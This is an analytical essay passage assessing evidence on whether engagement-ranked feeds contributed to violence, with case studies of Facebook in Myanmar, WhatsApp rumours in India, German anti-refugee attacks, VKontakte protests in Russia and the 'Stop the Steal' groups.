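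Facebook ranked posts by engagement before MSI, and Rohingya plaintiffs who sued the company date the practice to 2009. The details are unclear, and in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), judges on the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit disagreed about what the plaintiffs had alleged. Judge Ryan Nelson wrote that the 2009 algorithm was not tailored to individual users, but Judge Marsha Berzon pointed to passages in the complaint about recommendations based on users' earlier interests.

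The closest thing to direct evidence from Myanmar comes from an activist who worked on Panzagar ("flower speech"), a local campaign that encouraged people to answer hateful posts with messages of peace. After the Mandalay riots, Facebook released a sticker pack for the campaign. According to the activist, Facebook's algorithms counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and so showed the post to more people. A formula that counts responses without regard to their content would have this effect. However, the activist could see the system only from outside, and the account includes no figure for the extra reach.

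Other testimony is equally consistent with an unranked feed. Sawyeddollah, a young Rohingya refugee, told Amnesty that he began to see a flood of anti-Rohingya posts after he added people from other ethnic groups as friends, and that many of these new friends were posting the same thing. A chronological feed would also have shown him their posts.

The court also raised the possibility that Facebook's algorithm was the same everywhere. If so, the algorithm alone cannot explain why mass killing happened in Myanmar and not in the many other countries where people used Facebook. The plaintiffs answered that people who were new to the internet were unusually susceptible. A better answer is that a ranker might do grave damage only where somebody is supplying incitement and an army is ready to act on it. Facebook later saw inflammatory content fall when it demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and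 Ethiopia, so the way posts spread probably mattered in Myanmar as well. But nobody has published a measurement of ranking's effect there in 2017.

### Comparing places with and without coverage

Researchers have tried to determine whether access to Facebook was associated with more violence. The economist Tuuli Tähtinen compared areas of Myanmar with different levels of mobile phone coverage. Most people there go online by phone, mainly through the Facebook app, so coverage can serve as a proxy for access to Facebook.

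Tähtinen's conclusions changed between versions of *When Facebook Is the Internet*. Tähtinen (2021) used a sudden change in Facebook's availability, treated local coverage as independent of other causes of conflict, and concluded that social media had reduced conflict on average. In the revised version, Tähtinen (2024) describes associations instead of causal effects. She finds no sign that access was associated with a higher probability or intensity of ethnic conflict, and her summary of the results no longer includes the average reduction.

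The average effect deserves little weight, because it changed from a reduction in conflict to no effect between the two versions. Both versions contain an exception. In 2021 she suggested that inflammatory posts might escalate conflict in areas where ethnic tension was already high. In 2024 she reported suggestive evidence that Facebook's availability was associated with a slightly higher probability of conflict in the context of the Rohingya crisis. This exception is more consistent across the versions, but it is small, and it concerns the region where the army was driving people out. Villages with a mobile signal may also lie closer to roads and barracks, and their residents can report an attack more easily. People can also use a signal to make phone calls, which are enough to organize a mob.

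A comparison of places also misses any effect that spread across the whole country. If posts persuaded people in Yangon to back the army, or taught soldiers from other regions to despise the Rohingya, villages without coverage would be as likely to be burned as villages with it, and the study would find no difference. Tähtinen's null result is therefore evidence against Facebook as a local trigger of conflict in most of Myanmar, but much weaker evidence against Facebook as an instrument of national propaganda.

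### What a survey of attitudes can and cannot settle

For *Social Media Alone Isn't Making Us More Intolerant* (2025), Samet, Arriola and Matanock surveyed a representative sample of 4,280 people across all 14 of Myanmar's states and regions in 2018. They asked whether it was acceptable to work with, live near or marry someone of a different ethnicity or religion. Intolerance was high everywhere, but highest among those who were least online. Among internet users, those who used Facebook more often were no more intolerant than the rest.

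The researchers' explanation is that Facebook users were younger, more urban and better educated than the general population. These differences also limit what the comparison can prove. In a hypothetical case, 70% of future users might have accepted a neighbor of another religion before they joined, compared with 50% of everyone else. If Facebook then lowered the users' figure to 60%, a later survey would still find users ten points more tolerant, even though Facebook had made them less tolerant. The actual survey found no pattern by frequency of use, which is stronger evidence against a large effect, though heavy and light users may differ in other ways. Unlike the German study of Facebook outages, neither this survey nor Tähtinen's study could draw on a clean interruption of the service.

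Even a perfect measure of attitudes would leave out much of what critics allege. Posts can help organize violence without changing anyone's opinion of minorities, by identifying targets for people who are already hostile. The Mandalay rumor singled out the owners of one tea shop, and there were too few rioters to have much effect on a national average. During the 2017 campaign, somebody posted the passport page of an aid worker who had spoken to a journalist. By the time he saw it, people had shared it about 200 times and were writing that he should die. Within hours, the UN told him to leave the country.

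Posts can also enable violence by convincing soldiers and officials that the public will approve or at least not object. The survey asked about other ethnicities and religions in general, so a respondent could be glad to work beside a Christian and still want the Rohingya driven out as foreign invaders, as the army and the nationalist monks described them. Victoire Rio, a digital rights researcher who has worked with civil society groups in Myanmar, argues that years of campaigning on Facebook produced the overwhelming public support for the army in 2017. The survey weakens the simplest version of her account, under which people who were rarely online should have been less hostile than users. But those people might have heard the same messages from monks, relatives and state media.

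Samet and colleagues accept part of this. They do not excuse Facebook's moderation failures, and they suggest that social media causes harm more through how bad actors use it than through any change in users' attitudes.

### The army's own part

In Myanmar the most powerful of those actors was the army. Samet and colleagues point out that it conducted similar campaigns against the Rohingya in 1978 and 1991–92. Between campaigns the state restricted where Rohingya could travel, study and work, a system that Amnesty classifies as apartheid. According to LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026), the International Court of Justice held that decades of discrimination and hate speech had contributed to the genocide; Facebook did not exist for most of those decades.

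The army then became one of Facebook's best-organized users. In October 2018 The New York Times reported that hundreds of military personnel had taken part in a covert operation on the site that began about five years earlier. They created troll accounts and pages about news and celebrities, then flooded the pages with inflammatory posts and comments when most people were online. The army also posted openly, and by the end of 2017 the page of its commander, Min Aung Hlaing, had 1.3 million followers and that of his office had 2.7 million. On 1 September 2017, a week into the military campaign against the Rohingya, he posted that the country had "no Rohingya race". The civilian government also took part, and the page of its leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, regularly carried photographs of dead villagers and blamed "extremist Bengali terrorists", with "Bengali" being a common slur for the Rohingya.

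Much of the army's covert campaign would have worked without a ranker. People who follow a celebrity page see its posts in a chronological feed, where posting at peak hours is especially effective. The army needed a large, free audience and a company that failed to notice the deception for years. An engagement ranker may have given the troll accounts more influence, because each comment they left could lift a post in other people's feeds. This is a reasonable inference from how such rankers work, but the reporting on the covert pages includes no measurement of the effect.

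Facebook's moderation failures are much better documented. In August 2018 Reuters and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley identified more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims, some of which had been on Facebook since 2012. One from 2013 urged readers to fight them as Hitler had fought the Jews. The UN investigators repeatedly reported a post that called a human rights defender a traitor and drew calls for his murder, and they found Facebook's response "slow and ineffective". In November 2018 Facebook conceded that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence, but it made no such concession about its ranking.

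Given the army's earlier campaigns, it is hard to believe that it needed Facebook to carry out the one in 2017, but that campaign might have been smaller or less popular without Facebook. The evidence supports the view that Facebook contributed to violence, most clearly in Mandalay. Because the company neglected the Burmese language, it would have done damage under any ranking rule. The ranking algorithm's share of the harm could be anywhere from slight to substantial.

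### The claims against Meta

No court has assessed that share either. In December 2021 Rohingya refugees began parallel cases against Meta in the United States and the United Kingdom. The American plaintiffs, suing anonymously on behalf of a larger class, sought at least $150 billion. They argued that Facebook was a defective product because it encouraged hateful posts with likes and comments, amplified those posts, and gave users no way to report them in Burmese. A district court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had missed a two-year deadline.

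On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on a different ground. Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law, bars American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. The judges held that matching users with posts is publishing, even when an algorithm does it to maximize engagement. They added that the complaint did not plausibly allege that the algorithm had treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from any others. Treating all posts alike helped Meta legally, but it is also why an engagement objective exposes third parties to harm.

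All three judges nevertheless wrote that their court had interpreted Section 230 too broadly. Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would have held that the statute did not bar these claims if precedent had allowed it. Nelson preferred to wait for a case about a modern, personalized algorithm, and doubted that Facebook counts as a product. The plaintiffs asked for a larger panel of the court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). The Ninth Circuit's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026), dated 1 November, does not include the case among those the court has agreed to rehear.

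Even if the plaintiffs won on Section 230, the suit might stay dismissed because the appeal judges never addressed the missed deadline, as the law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*. Because the case ended so early, the judges assumed the plaintiffs' description of the ranker was true, and neither side has had to produce evidence of what the ranker did in Myanmar.

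The British case was still active when Amnesty published its report in September 2022. By then another group of refugees had complained to government contact points under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, and American officials were considering the complaint. The group had asked Meta to pay for a $1 million education project in the camps in Bangladesh, and the company replied in February 2021 that it "doesn't directly engage in philanthropic activities".

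## Violence on networks with and without ranked feeds: India, Germany and Russia

In Myanmar, an engagement ranker, negligent moderation and army propaganda operated at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. India, Germany and Russia allow narrower comparisons. In India, rumors that preceded dozens of mob attacks spread over WhatsApp, a messaging service without an engagement-ranked feed. In Germany, two economists compared attacks on refugees in ordinary weeks with attacks in weeks when Facebook or the internet had outages. In Russia, an accident in a social network's early history left some cities with many more users than others.

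### Child-kidnapping rumors in India

WhatsApp, which belongs to Facebook's parent company, shows the messages in a chat in the order they arrive. A rumor reaches a new reader only if somebody sends it on. WhatsApp also encrypts messages end to end, so the company cannot read them or rank them by content. Business Standard's *Child-lifting rumours caused 69 mob attacks, 33 deaths in last 18 months* (2018) describes a 2018 letter in which the company told the Indian government that at most a quarter of its users belonged to groups, that most groups had fewer than ten members, and that nine in ten messages went from one person to one other.

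*When fake news sparks violence* (Chitravanshi, 2018) traces the killings to a hoax that began in eastern India by mid-2017. The rumor was that strangers were sedating and abducting children, and mobs in Jharkhand killed six falsely accused men. A year later it had spread across much of the country. One version used a safety film by a Pakistani child welfare group, in which a man on a motorbike snatches a child from a street in Karachi, then brings him back and holds up a warning to parents. Somebody cut the ending, and the messages sent with the clip placed the kidnapping in Bangalore. According to the BBC's *Social media rumours in India*, mobs killed an estimated ten people after the clip went viral in June 2018. In Assam, villagers killed two men from the state's largest city who had stopped to ask for directions.

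The Pulitzer Center, reporting on a mob that killed five men in the village of Rainpada, noted that no official body was counting such deaths. The fullest tally comes from IndiaSpend, a data journalism organization whose analysis Business Standard published. IndiaSpend searched English-language news reports and found 69 mob attacks between January 2017 and 5 July 2018, which killed 33 people and injured at least 99. Its yearly figures, 11 and 24 deaths, add up to 35, so the count is approximate. It found only one earlier case, from 2012. The BBC, which required more confirmation for each case and counted only deaths, found that 31 people were killed in 23 incidents, 20 of them between April and July 2018.

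None of the 69 attacks in IndiaSpend's tally turned out to involve a kidnapper. The violence also did not match the official kidnapping figures. Jharkhand had the most deaths but ranked 19th for recorded child abductions, while Uttar Pradesh, which ranked first, had no attacks in the tally.

The press called these killings the "WhatsApp lynchings", which overstates the evidence. News reports eventually attributed 77% of the attacks to false stories on social media but named WhatsApp as the source in only 19 cases, or 28%. Reporters may often not have known which app people had used, and neighbors could also have repeated the rumor in person.

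### Why people forwarded the rumors

For *WhatsApp Vigilantes*, a London School of Economics study with funding from WhatsApp, Banaji and Bhat held focus groups and interviews with users in four large states in 2019. They looked at all kinds of lynching, including attacks on people accused of killing or smuggling cows. They concluded that the falsehoods that helped form mobs spread mostly because of prejudice and ideology, and less because of ignorance or poor digital literacy. Technically capable Hindu men of the upper and middle castes were more likely to forward hateful material than Muslims, women and people of lower caste, particularly those with little technical skill.

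Banaji and Bhat explain the child-kidnapping rumors differently. People forwarded them because they mistrusted strangers in general and trusted whoever had sent the message. Some believed they had a civic duty to threaten or attack suspicious outsiders. IndiaSpend's counts fit this distinction. The press reported the religion of 17 people killed over kidnapping rumors, and 14 of them were Hindus. In IndiaSpend's separate count of cow-related attacks, 88% of the dead were Muslims. The finding about prejudice therefore explains the cow-related killings better than the killings over kidnapping rumors, which made WhatsApp notorious.

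Users also told Banaji and Bhat that, of the hundreds of messages they received, the ones that stood out felt immediate or could shock. Facebook's ranker would push such messages up the feed, but on WhatsApp people selected them by choosing what to forward. Checking messages against television or newspapers did not always help, because these often carried the same stereotypes and sometimes the same false stories.

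This is good evidence that alarming rumors can outcompete other messages without a ranker. It does not show how many of the victims would have lived without WhatsApp, because focus groups record the reasons people give for their behavior and there was no comparable case without the app.

### Limits on forwarding

WhatsApp responded by labeling forwarded messages and limiting how many groups a user could send a message to at once. Like Facebook's demotion of deep reshares, this limit slows messages regardless of their content.

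Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that everyone who forwards a rumor sends it to 20 groups of ten people, and that one recipient in 25 forwards it. Each forwarder then produces eight more, and after five rounds about 33,000 people are forwarding the rumor. If forwarding is limited to five groups, each forwarder produces two more, and after five rounds there are 32. The rumor is still spreading and may reach the same villages later, but the police and the press have time to deny it. The limit makes a duller rumor, which only one recipient in 60 forwards, die out. A forwarding limit is therefore least effective against the most alarming rumors, and a determined user can get around it by forwarding the message again.

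The killings became less frequent but did not stop. In August 2019, mobs in the state of Bihar killed five people in eight attacks over the same kind of rumor, although police said no child was missing in those areas. Scroll.in, which appears to have used the same database as IndiaSpend, reported these attacks and a total of 44 deaths since 2012. That implies about ten deaths in the 14 months after early July 2018, compared with 24 in the six months before. The forwarding limit may have contributed to the decline, but police had also made at least 181 arrests, the rumor had become widely known as a hoax, and it may have faded on its own.

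### Facebook posts and attacks on refugees in Germany

*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in 4,466 German municipalities between January 2015 and February 2017, a period in which about a million refugees arrived. Two thirds of the incidents were damage to refugees' housing. The rest included 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson.

The study combines two measures. For the amount of hostile talk on Facebook each week, Müller and Schwarz counted posts containing the German word for "refugee" on the page of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that let any user post there. For each town's exposure to that talk, they used the share of residents who had been active on the page. In simplified form, they estimated

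$$\text{attacks}_{mw} = \beta\,(\text{users}_m \times \text{posts}_w) + \text{town}_m + \text{week}_w + \text{controls}$$

where $m$ is a municipality, $w$ is a week, and attacks are relative to the number of asylum seekers in the town. The town term absorbs lasting local differences, such as an established neo-Nazi scene. The week term absorbs national events that affect every town equally. What remains is $\beta$, which is positive if a surge in refugee posts comes with a larger rise in attacks in towns with many users of the page than in towns with few.

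It was positive, and Müller and Schwarz illustrate its size with two cities, Bochum and Hannover, that differ by about one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in AfD page users per resident. If a quiet week were followed by a heated one with about 123 more refugee posts, attacks would rise more in the city with more users, and the difference would equal 35% of the national average. The AfD's vote share did not predict such a rise once they accounted for Facebook users, and neither did posts on the same page about Muslims or the European Union.

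Müller and Schwarz used technical failures to rule out the possibility that towns with many AfD Facebook users simply react more strongly to bad news from any source, including television. These failures cut people off from Facebook without changing their opinions or the news. The researchers found 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe internet outage in a given week, and eight large failures of Facebook across Germany. Attacks were about 70% below average during the internet outages and about 40% below average in the weeks of the Facebook failures. In both cases, the extra violence in towns with heavy Facebook use during heated weeks disappeared.

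These percentages are uncertain because they rest on few incidents or few weeks. A municipality recorded an incident in fewer than one week in a hundred, so 313 ordinary municipality-weeks would contain about two incidents. If the places with outages were typical, the 70% figure depends on one or two attacks that did not happen. The 40% figure compares a handful of weeks with all the others, and those weeks may have been calmer for unrelated reasons. Comparing heavy-use and light-use towns within the same weeks avoids that problem and gives a result in the same direction. Müller and Schwarz also assigned fake outages at random 500 times, and the real outages gave a stronger result than 97% of the fake internet outages and 95% of the fake Facebook failures. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but the possibility is not negligible.

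### The press figures and their critics

An earlier draft became famous in August 2018, when The New York Times reported that attacks rose by about 50% wherever Facebook use per person was one standard deviation above the national average. Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* (2018) noted that the researchers had apparently already lowered that figure to 35%. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018), objected that the number measured differences between towns, not Facebook's overall importance. He preferred another estimate the researchers had given the newspaper, which attributed a tenth of all anti-refugee violence to the effect. The two estimates are compatible, because most towns in most weeks had neither many AfD users nor a surge of posts.

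Critics also made fun of the study's backup measure of Facebook use. Facebook did not provide local usage data, so Müller and Schwarz located people who had been active on the German page of Nutella, the chocolate spread. They found 21,915, or only about five per municipality. But the main result uses the AfD page and does not depend on the Nutella data.

Cowen's more interesting objection was that racist feeling does not fade just because thugs cannot open Facebook for a few days. If outages do reduce attacks, he argued, people were probably using Facebook to organize them, as they might once have used the telephone. The 2019 draft gives some reason to doubt this. Müller and Schwarz found a link between Facebook posts and arson, assault and property damage, but no significant link for incidents at demonstrations, which take the most organizing. Their explanation is that hostile posts push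 some people who are already close to violence into committing it, and this influence could also stop within days of an outage starting.

### Why an outage cannot isolate the ranker

None of the study's 12 data sources records how Facebook ranked content, although The New Republic's *A new study links Facebook use to racial violence* credited the study with findings about Facebook's algorithms. A Facebook outage removes groups, event pages, comments and the AfD page along with the ranked feed, so it matches only the first of the three counterfactuals, no platform.

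Suppose a group of towns has ten attacks in a normal week and six in a week without Facebook. With a chronological feed, the number might have stayed at ten, because people who followed the AfD page would still have seen its posts. It might also have dropped to six, if most of the people the posts provoked had seen them only because of ranking. We can't tell from the outage where between six and ten the number would have fallen, or whether it would have fallen in that range at all. To find out, the company would have had to keep Facebook running and switch some whole towns to a chronological feed.

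The link between posts and attacks was about a third stronger in places where the AfD page's users received one standard deviation more likes per person, which is consistent with ranking playing a role. But likes are also a sign of an active local group of sympathizers, who might encourage each other however the feed is ordered.

A later study, *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024), examined Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, which fines social media companies that fail to remove hateful posts. It found that posts became less hateful after the law and that people used the moderated platforms more. Anti-refugee hate crimes fell by 1% for each standard deviation of exposure to far-right social media. The effect is small, but it supports the view that the content of posts contributed to the violence, since the law left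 people as free as before to use Facebook for ordinary communication.

### VKontakte and the Russian protests of 2011

Outages last only days, so they can't show the effects of years of access to a network. To estimate those, researchers need places where access differs for reasons unrelated to politics. The early spread of VKontakte (VK), Russia's most popular social network, created such differences. Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. He invited members through a student forum and approved each account himself, so the first users were mostly his fellow students. Friends and relatives in their home cities joined next, and those cities kept their lead for years because a network is more useful when more of a person's acquaintances are on it.

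Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, used this history to study the demonstrations that followed the fraudulent parliamentary elections of December 2011. For each of 625 cities, they counted the students who had attended the university in the same five-year cohort as Durov. They controlled for the numbers in the cohorts just before and after his, because cities that always send many students to Saint Petersburg may be unusual in other ways. Whether a city sent slightly more students in Durov's years than in the years around them is close to chance. Among these cohorts, only the size of Durov's predicted how many people in a city used VK in 2011.

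By this method, 10% more VK users in a city raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. VK use in 2011 did not predict where people had protested before VK existed (in the last years of the Soviet Union, in the labor disputes around 2000 or in 2005), so it is unlikely that VK merely caught on in cities already prone to protest. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023), in *Social media and protest participation*, report that the results hold after they corrected mistakes in two control variables.

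VK seems to have increased protests by helping people coordinate rather than by turning them against the government. Its effect was larger in bigger cities, where strangers find it harder to organize. Protests were smaller where users were divided between VK and Facebook, although people discussed the fraud on both. In 87 of the 133 cities with protests, activists had set up VK communities or event pages for them. The ruling party's vote, meanwhile, was higher where VK was more common, and political posts on VK were on average neutral or favorable to the authorities.

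The research on these protests does not establish whether VK ranked its feed by predicted engagement in 2011. This matters little for the study's main estimate, because Durov's classmates affected how many people in a city had VK, while the software was the same everywhere. The result therefore measures the effect of the whole network, as the German outages do, but over a longer period. An open community that announced the time and square of a protest could be useful without ranking, although ranking might have helped people find it.

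Most of these demonstrations were peaceful, and many people would count them as a benefit of social media. But Enikolopov and colleagues warn that easier coordination may also lead to more extremism and hate crime, and they cite research by Bursztyn, Egorov, Enikolopov and Petrova on VK, xenophobia and hate crime in Russia. If VK increases hate crime by making coordination easier, its effect should be largest for attacks that take several people, and in cities where many residents already held nationalist views before they could find each other online.

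### A simulated network with and without ranking

None of these studies compares a ranked feed with an unranked one on the same network. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) made this comparison in a simulation. It gave 500 artificial users personalities drawn from an American election survey and used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to decide what each user posted, what they reposted and whom they followed. Over 10,000 steps, the users formed partisan camps. A tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts, and more partisan users attracted slightly more followers.

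Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems arise without recommendation algorithms. Their basic model does not quite support this, because it included a crude engagement ranker. It filled half of each user's ten-post feed with posts from accounts the user did not follow, favoring those with many reposts. A variant that chose these posts by recency alone is better evidence for the conclusion.

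In that variant, the most popular user had 56 followers on average, compared with 203 in the basic model, although the average user had 6.9 in both. Ranking thus concentrated attention on a few accounts. But without it, users were just as divided by party, and the link between partisanship and popularity became stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more in an unfiltered feed. Replacing the engagement ranker with one that favored posts showing empathy and reasoning was the only change that substantially weakened this link, though it made attention slightly more unequal.

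However, the effects on extremity are small. In the basic model, the correlation between partisanship and followers averaged 0.11 and was 0.01 in one of the five runs. Two other language models produced the same broad patterns. But all such models learned from text that people wrote on real platforms, often ones with ranked feeds, so they may reproduce clichés about partisans. The simulated users also cannot get bored and leave, or attack anyone offline.

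Simulated users sometimes respond as people do. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a test with 13,835 simulated users. Adding verified news to their feeds changed their behavior in the same direction as in a comparable experiment on humans. Moving news to the top of the feed had a larger effect than adding more of it, which suggests that position matters a good deal. But a simulation that correctly predicts whether people click on news is only weakly supported as a model of how a society divides into camps over time.

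### What crowds need besides a ranker

Researchers in all three countries agree that a crowd forms only when people are already afraid or angry. Müller and Schwarz write that social media does not create hate crime "out of thin air", and the Russian protesters had watched an election being stolen. People also have to stay focused on that fear or anger. In Germany, the link between refugee posts and attacks weakened in weeks when the Brexit vote, Donald Trump's election or the European football championship dominated the news.

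Enough of these people must then be able to act together. In Russia, having more VK users in a city made no difference to protest until their number passed a threshold, presumably because few people will turn up to a demonstration they expect to be tiny. An Indian lynch mob needs far fewer participants, and they live close together, so a handful of forwarded messages can be enough.

People also weigh what will happen to them afterward. IndiaSpend found reports of arrests in only 21 of the 69 kidnapping-rumor cases, and Banaji and Bhat describe Indian politicians who rewarded the perpetrators of violence against Muslims. The Russian authorities, by contrast, charged more than 30 activists after clashes in Moscow in May 2012, and many of them faced years in prison. The protest movement then declined, although VK was as popular as ever and Durov had refused a security service request to block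 the protest communities.

A messaging app or an event page can bring potential participants in violence together without any ranking. But a message travels only as far as users choose to forward it, and most messages on WhatsApp go to one person. An engagement ranker can show a post to thousands of people who follow neither its author nor anyone who shared it. Ranking would make the most difference where potential participants are numerous but scattered and do not yet know of each other.

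## The "Stop the Steal" groups on Facebook, 2020 to 2021

In November 2020, many Americans wrongly believed that Democrats had stolen the presidential election from Donald Trump. Facebook's own staff later traced most of the "Stop the Steal" movement's growth on the site to invitations that group members sent to other people. A ranker might also have mattered a good deal in bringing believers together, since they lived all over the country and most had never met.

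Kylie Jane Kremer, a pro-Trump activist, opened the first "Stop the Steal" group while officials were still counting votes. It existed for 22 hours and 23 minutes and gained 361,292 members, who wrote 7,334 posts and 206,196 comments. Facebook removed it on 5 November because of calls for violence, and copies replaced it at once. Facebook acted against 43 of the 321 such groups that appeared by the end of the month. On 6 January 2021, Trump's supporters broke into the US Capitol to stop Congress from certifying the result.

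These counts come from *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol*, a 2022 draft by staff of the House committee that investigated the attack. The staff drew on Facebook's documents and on interviews with its employees. The other main source is an internal report that a Facebook task force finished in March 2021. BuzzFeed News published the full text the next month, after Facebook restricted employees' access to it.

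### How the groups grew

Facebook's researchers found that 67% of joins to Stop the Steal groups came through invitations, while about a third came from people who joined unprompted. Just 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of the invitations, and each of these "super-inviters" had invited more than 500 people. The top group had 137 of them, and 88 of the 137 were administrators of other Stop the Steal groups. At the other extreme, 82% of inviters had invited fewer than ten people. (BuzzFeed News, in *Hindsight Is 20/20*, the first article about the report, attributed 67% of the joins to the 137, but the full text keeps the two figures apart.)

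If people accepted invitations from super-inviters as often as they accepted others, about 20% of all joins came through super-inviters (30% of the 67% that came through invitations) and 47% through everyone else who sent invitations. The 20% figure may be too high, because nearly three quarters of the super-inviters had more than half of their friend requests rejected, and people may have ignored many of their group invitations too. Organizers started the groups and rebuilt them after each removal, but believers who invited a few friends probably added more members.

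Invitations bypass the feed's ranking, but letting one person send hundreds a day was a design choice, and Facebook's managers knew the risk. In 2020 one manager recalled that 500 users had sent 70,000 invitations to groups with false claims about vaccines, and that Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, had refused to limit them. The daily limit may once have been as high as 2,250. Facebook cut it to 100 in mid-October 2020 and later added an hourly limit of 30 for some users who added new friends to new groups. In the first Stop the Steal group, the limits stopped 400 people on 4 November and 250 the next day, but the group kept growing.

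Counting how people joined does not show whether they would have joined without an invitation, since anyone keen to join could have searched for the group. Facebook measured how lower limits on invitations affected groups in general. Confirmed invitations fell by 16 to 29%, but joins fell by only 3 to 5%. Either many people joined another way, or invitations account for a much smaller share of joins in ordinary groups than in the Stop the Steal groups.

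The recommender could have contributed directly to the unprompted third by showing people a group in their feed or in a list of suggestions. Suggestions probably contributed little, because from early October Facebook stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old, and from 20 October it also stopped recommending American groups that it classified as "civic", its term for groups with a good deal of political content. If the first block worked as intended, no Stop the Steal group was recommended in its first three weeks, and the original group gained all its members without being recommended.

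The feed's contribution is harder to dismiss. In WNYC Studios' *The Role Facebook Played in the Attack on the U.S. Capitol*, the reporter Ryan Mac described an internal post by a data scientist who estimated that claims of election fraud accounted for 10% of views of political content in the days after the vote. People who had seen such claims were presumably more willing to accept an invitation. We don't know how many of those views would also have occurred with a chronological feed.

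### Recommended groups in 2016 and 2019

Two earlier internal studies put more of the blame on Facebook's recommendations. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) described a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist at the company, who had found extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups. She wrote that 64% of all joins to extremist groups were "due to our recommendation tools", mainly two features that suggested groups to users.

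Other employees said the problem was not confined to Germany, but her figure describes different groups four years earlier, when Facebook still recommended such groups freely. It can't be applied to a movement that grew after Facebook had blocked recommendations of new groups. Comparing her 64% with the 67% that came through invitations in 2020 suggests that an extremist group can grow through whichever means of recruitment the platform still allows.

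In July 2019, another Facebook researcher created a test account for "Carol Smith", an invented 41-year-old conservative from North Carolina. Carol followed Fox News, Melania Trump and groups that mocked liberals. Within a day, Facebook's page recommendations had become polarizing. On the second day, Facebook suggested a group linked to QAnon, a conspiracy theory in which Trump battles a secret ring of child abusers. Carol did not join, but after a week her feed was full of extreme and conspiratorial posts, many from dubious groups run from abroad. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection* (2021) describes the test most fully.

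The test shows what Facebook would offer a user who engaged with the content it suggested, as the researcher did, according to CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation*. A single account cannot show how many real people received such suggestions or acted on them, and the test had no second account with a chronological feed or a different recommender for comparison.

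The Carol test and the 2016 figure may still help explain the audience that Stop the Steal started with. The committee's staff studied the Facebook activity of more than 300 people charged over the attack and estimated that at least 12% were QAnon believers, three times the share that court documents suggested. Recommendations in earlier years could have introduced some of them to QAnon. Those recommendations could also have added members to older pro-Trump groups such as Women4Trump, which Kremer and her mother ran and which organizers used to spread the new slogan. Facebook's report does not cover how those older groups gained their members.

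### The "break the glass" measures

Before the election, Facebook's civic integrity team prepared 63 emergency measures, which staff called "break the glass." Many changed how the feed ranked posts or which groups and pages Facebook recommended, so they replaced one ranker with another instead of switching ranking off. The committee's staff listed the dates of the most important measures.

| Measure | Started | Lifted | After the attack |
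|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations of groups under 21 days old | 4 October | Not lifted | Made permanent |
| No recommendations of civic groups | 20 October | Not lifted | Made permanent |
| Limit of 100 group invitations a day | Mid-October | 16 December | Restored, later lifted |
| Slower spread for links to unfamiliar websites | 9 October | 10 December | No restart listed |
| No new comments in groups with much hate and incitement | Late October | 1 December | Restored until 29 January |
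| Demotion of likely incitement | 26 October | 3 December | Restored until late January |
| Demotion of posts with keywords about voter fraud | 5 November | 30 November | Restored for two other false claims until 30 January |
| Demotion of low-quality news | 7 November | 10 December | Restored 13 January to 16 February |

(Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* differs on one point, reporting that the limits on invitations stayed in place after the election.)

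The demotion of likely incitement was meant to get around a weakness in automated moderation. Facebook removed posts automatically only when its software was 95% precise, meaning that 95 of every 100 posts it flagged broke the rules. For hate speech, this standard caught about 1% of the offending posts. To catch 10%, Facebook would have had to accept that more than three in four flagged posts didn't break the rules, an error rate that is intolerable for deletion but less so for demotion. The emergency rule therefore demoted each post in proportion to its estimated chance of breaking the rules, so a post with a 10% chance lost 10% of its ranking score. In April 2020 Mark Zuckerberg had restricted this method because he worried about its effect on the MSI metric. He later allowed it at full strength only in emergencies.

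Facebook's metric for violence and incitement rose by as much as 45% after election day and returned to its earlier level by the start of December. The company then set 8 December as its target for ending its 63 measures, and lifted at least 34 of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer, citing an internal spreadsheet, put the number at up to 22. Staff switched off three measures for groups too early by mistake and left them off, partly because the error was "not likely to be obvious".

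Haugen, who had worked on the civic integrity team, accused the company of putting growth before safety. Facebook answered that it had followed signals from its platform and from law enforcement, and that keeping stricter controls in place would not have prevented the attack. Fortune (2021) reported from the leaked documents that on 6 January managers approved further restrictions only after rioters had entered the Capitol. By then, users were reporting posts for incitement at about seven times the previous week's hourly rate, according to Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response*.

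### Did the measures work?

Facebook's own estimates of how well its changes worked are patchy. It had been giving extra ranking credit to posts from groups it considered unfit to recommend, and ending this reduced views of misinformation and other violations by 4.4%. Staff credited another change, which demoted people who repeatedly shared false posts, with a 42% drop in views of misinformation in civic groups. But they noted in the same internal document that misinformation's share of all group views stayed flat, so people may just have been looking at groups less.

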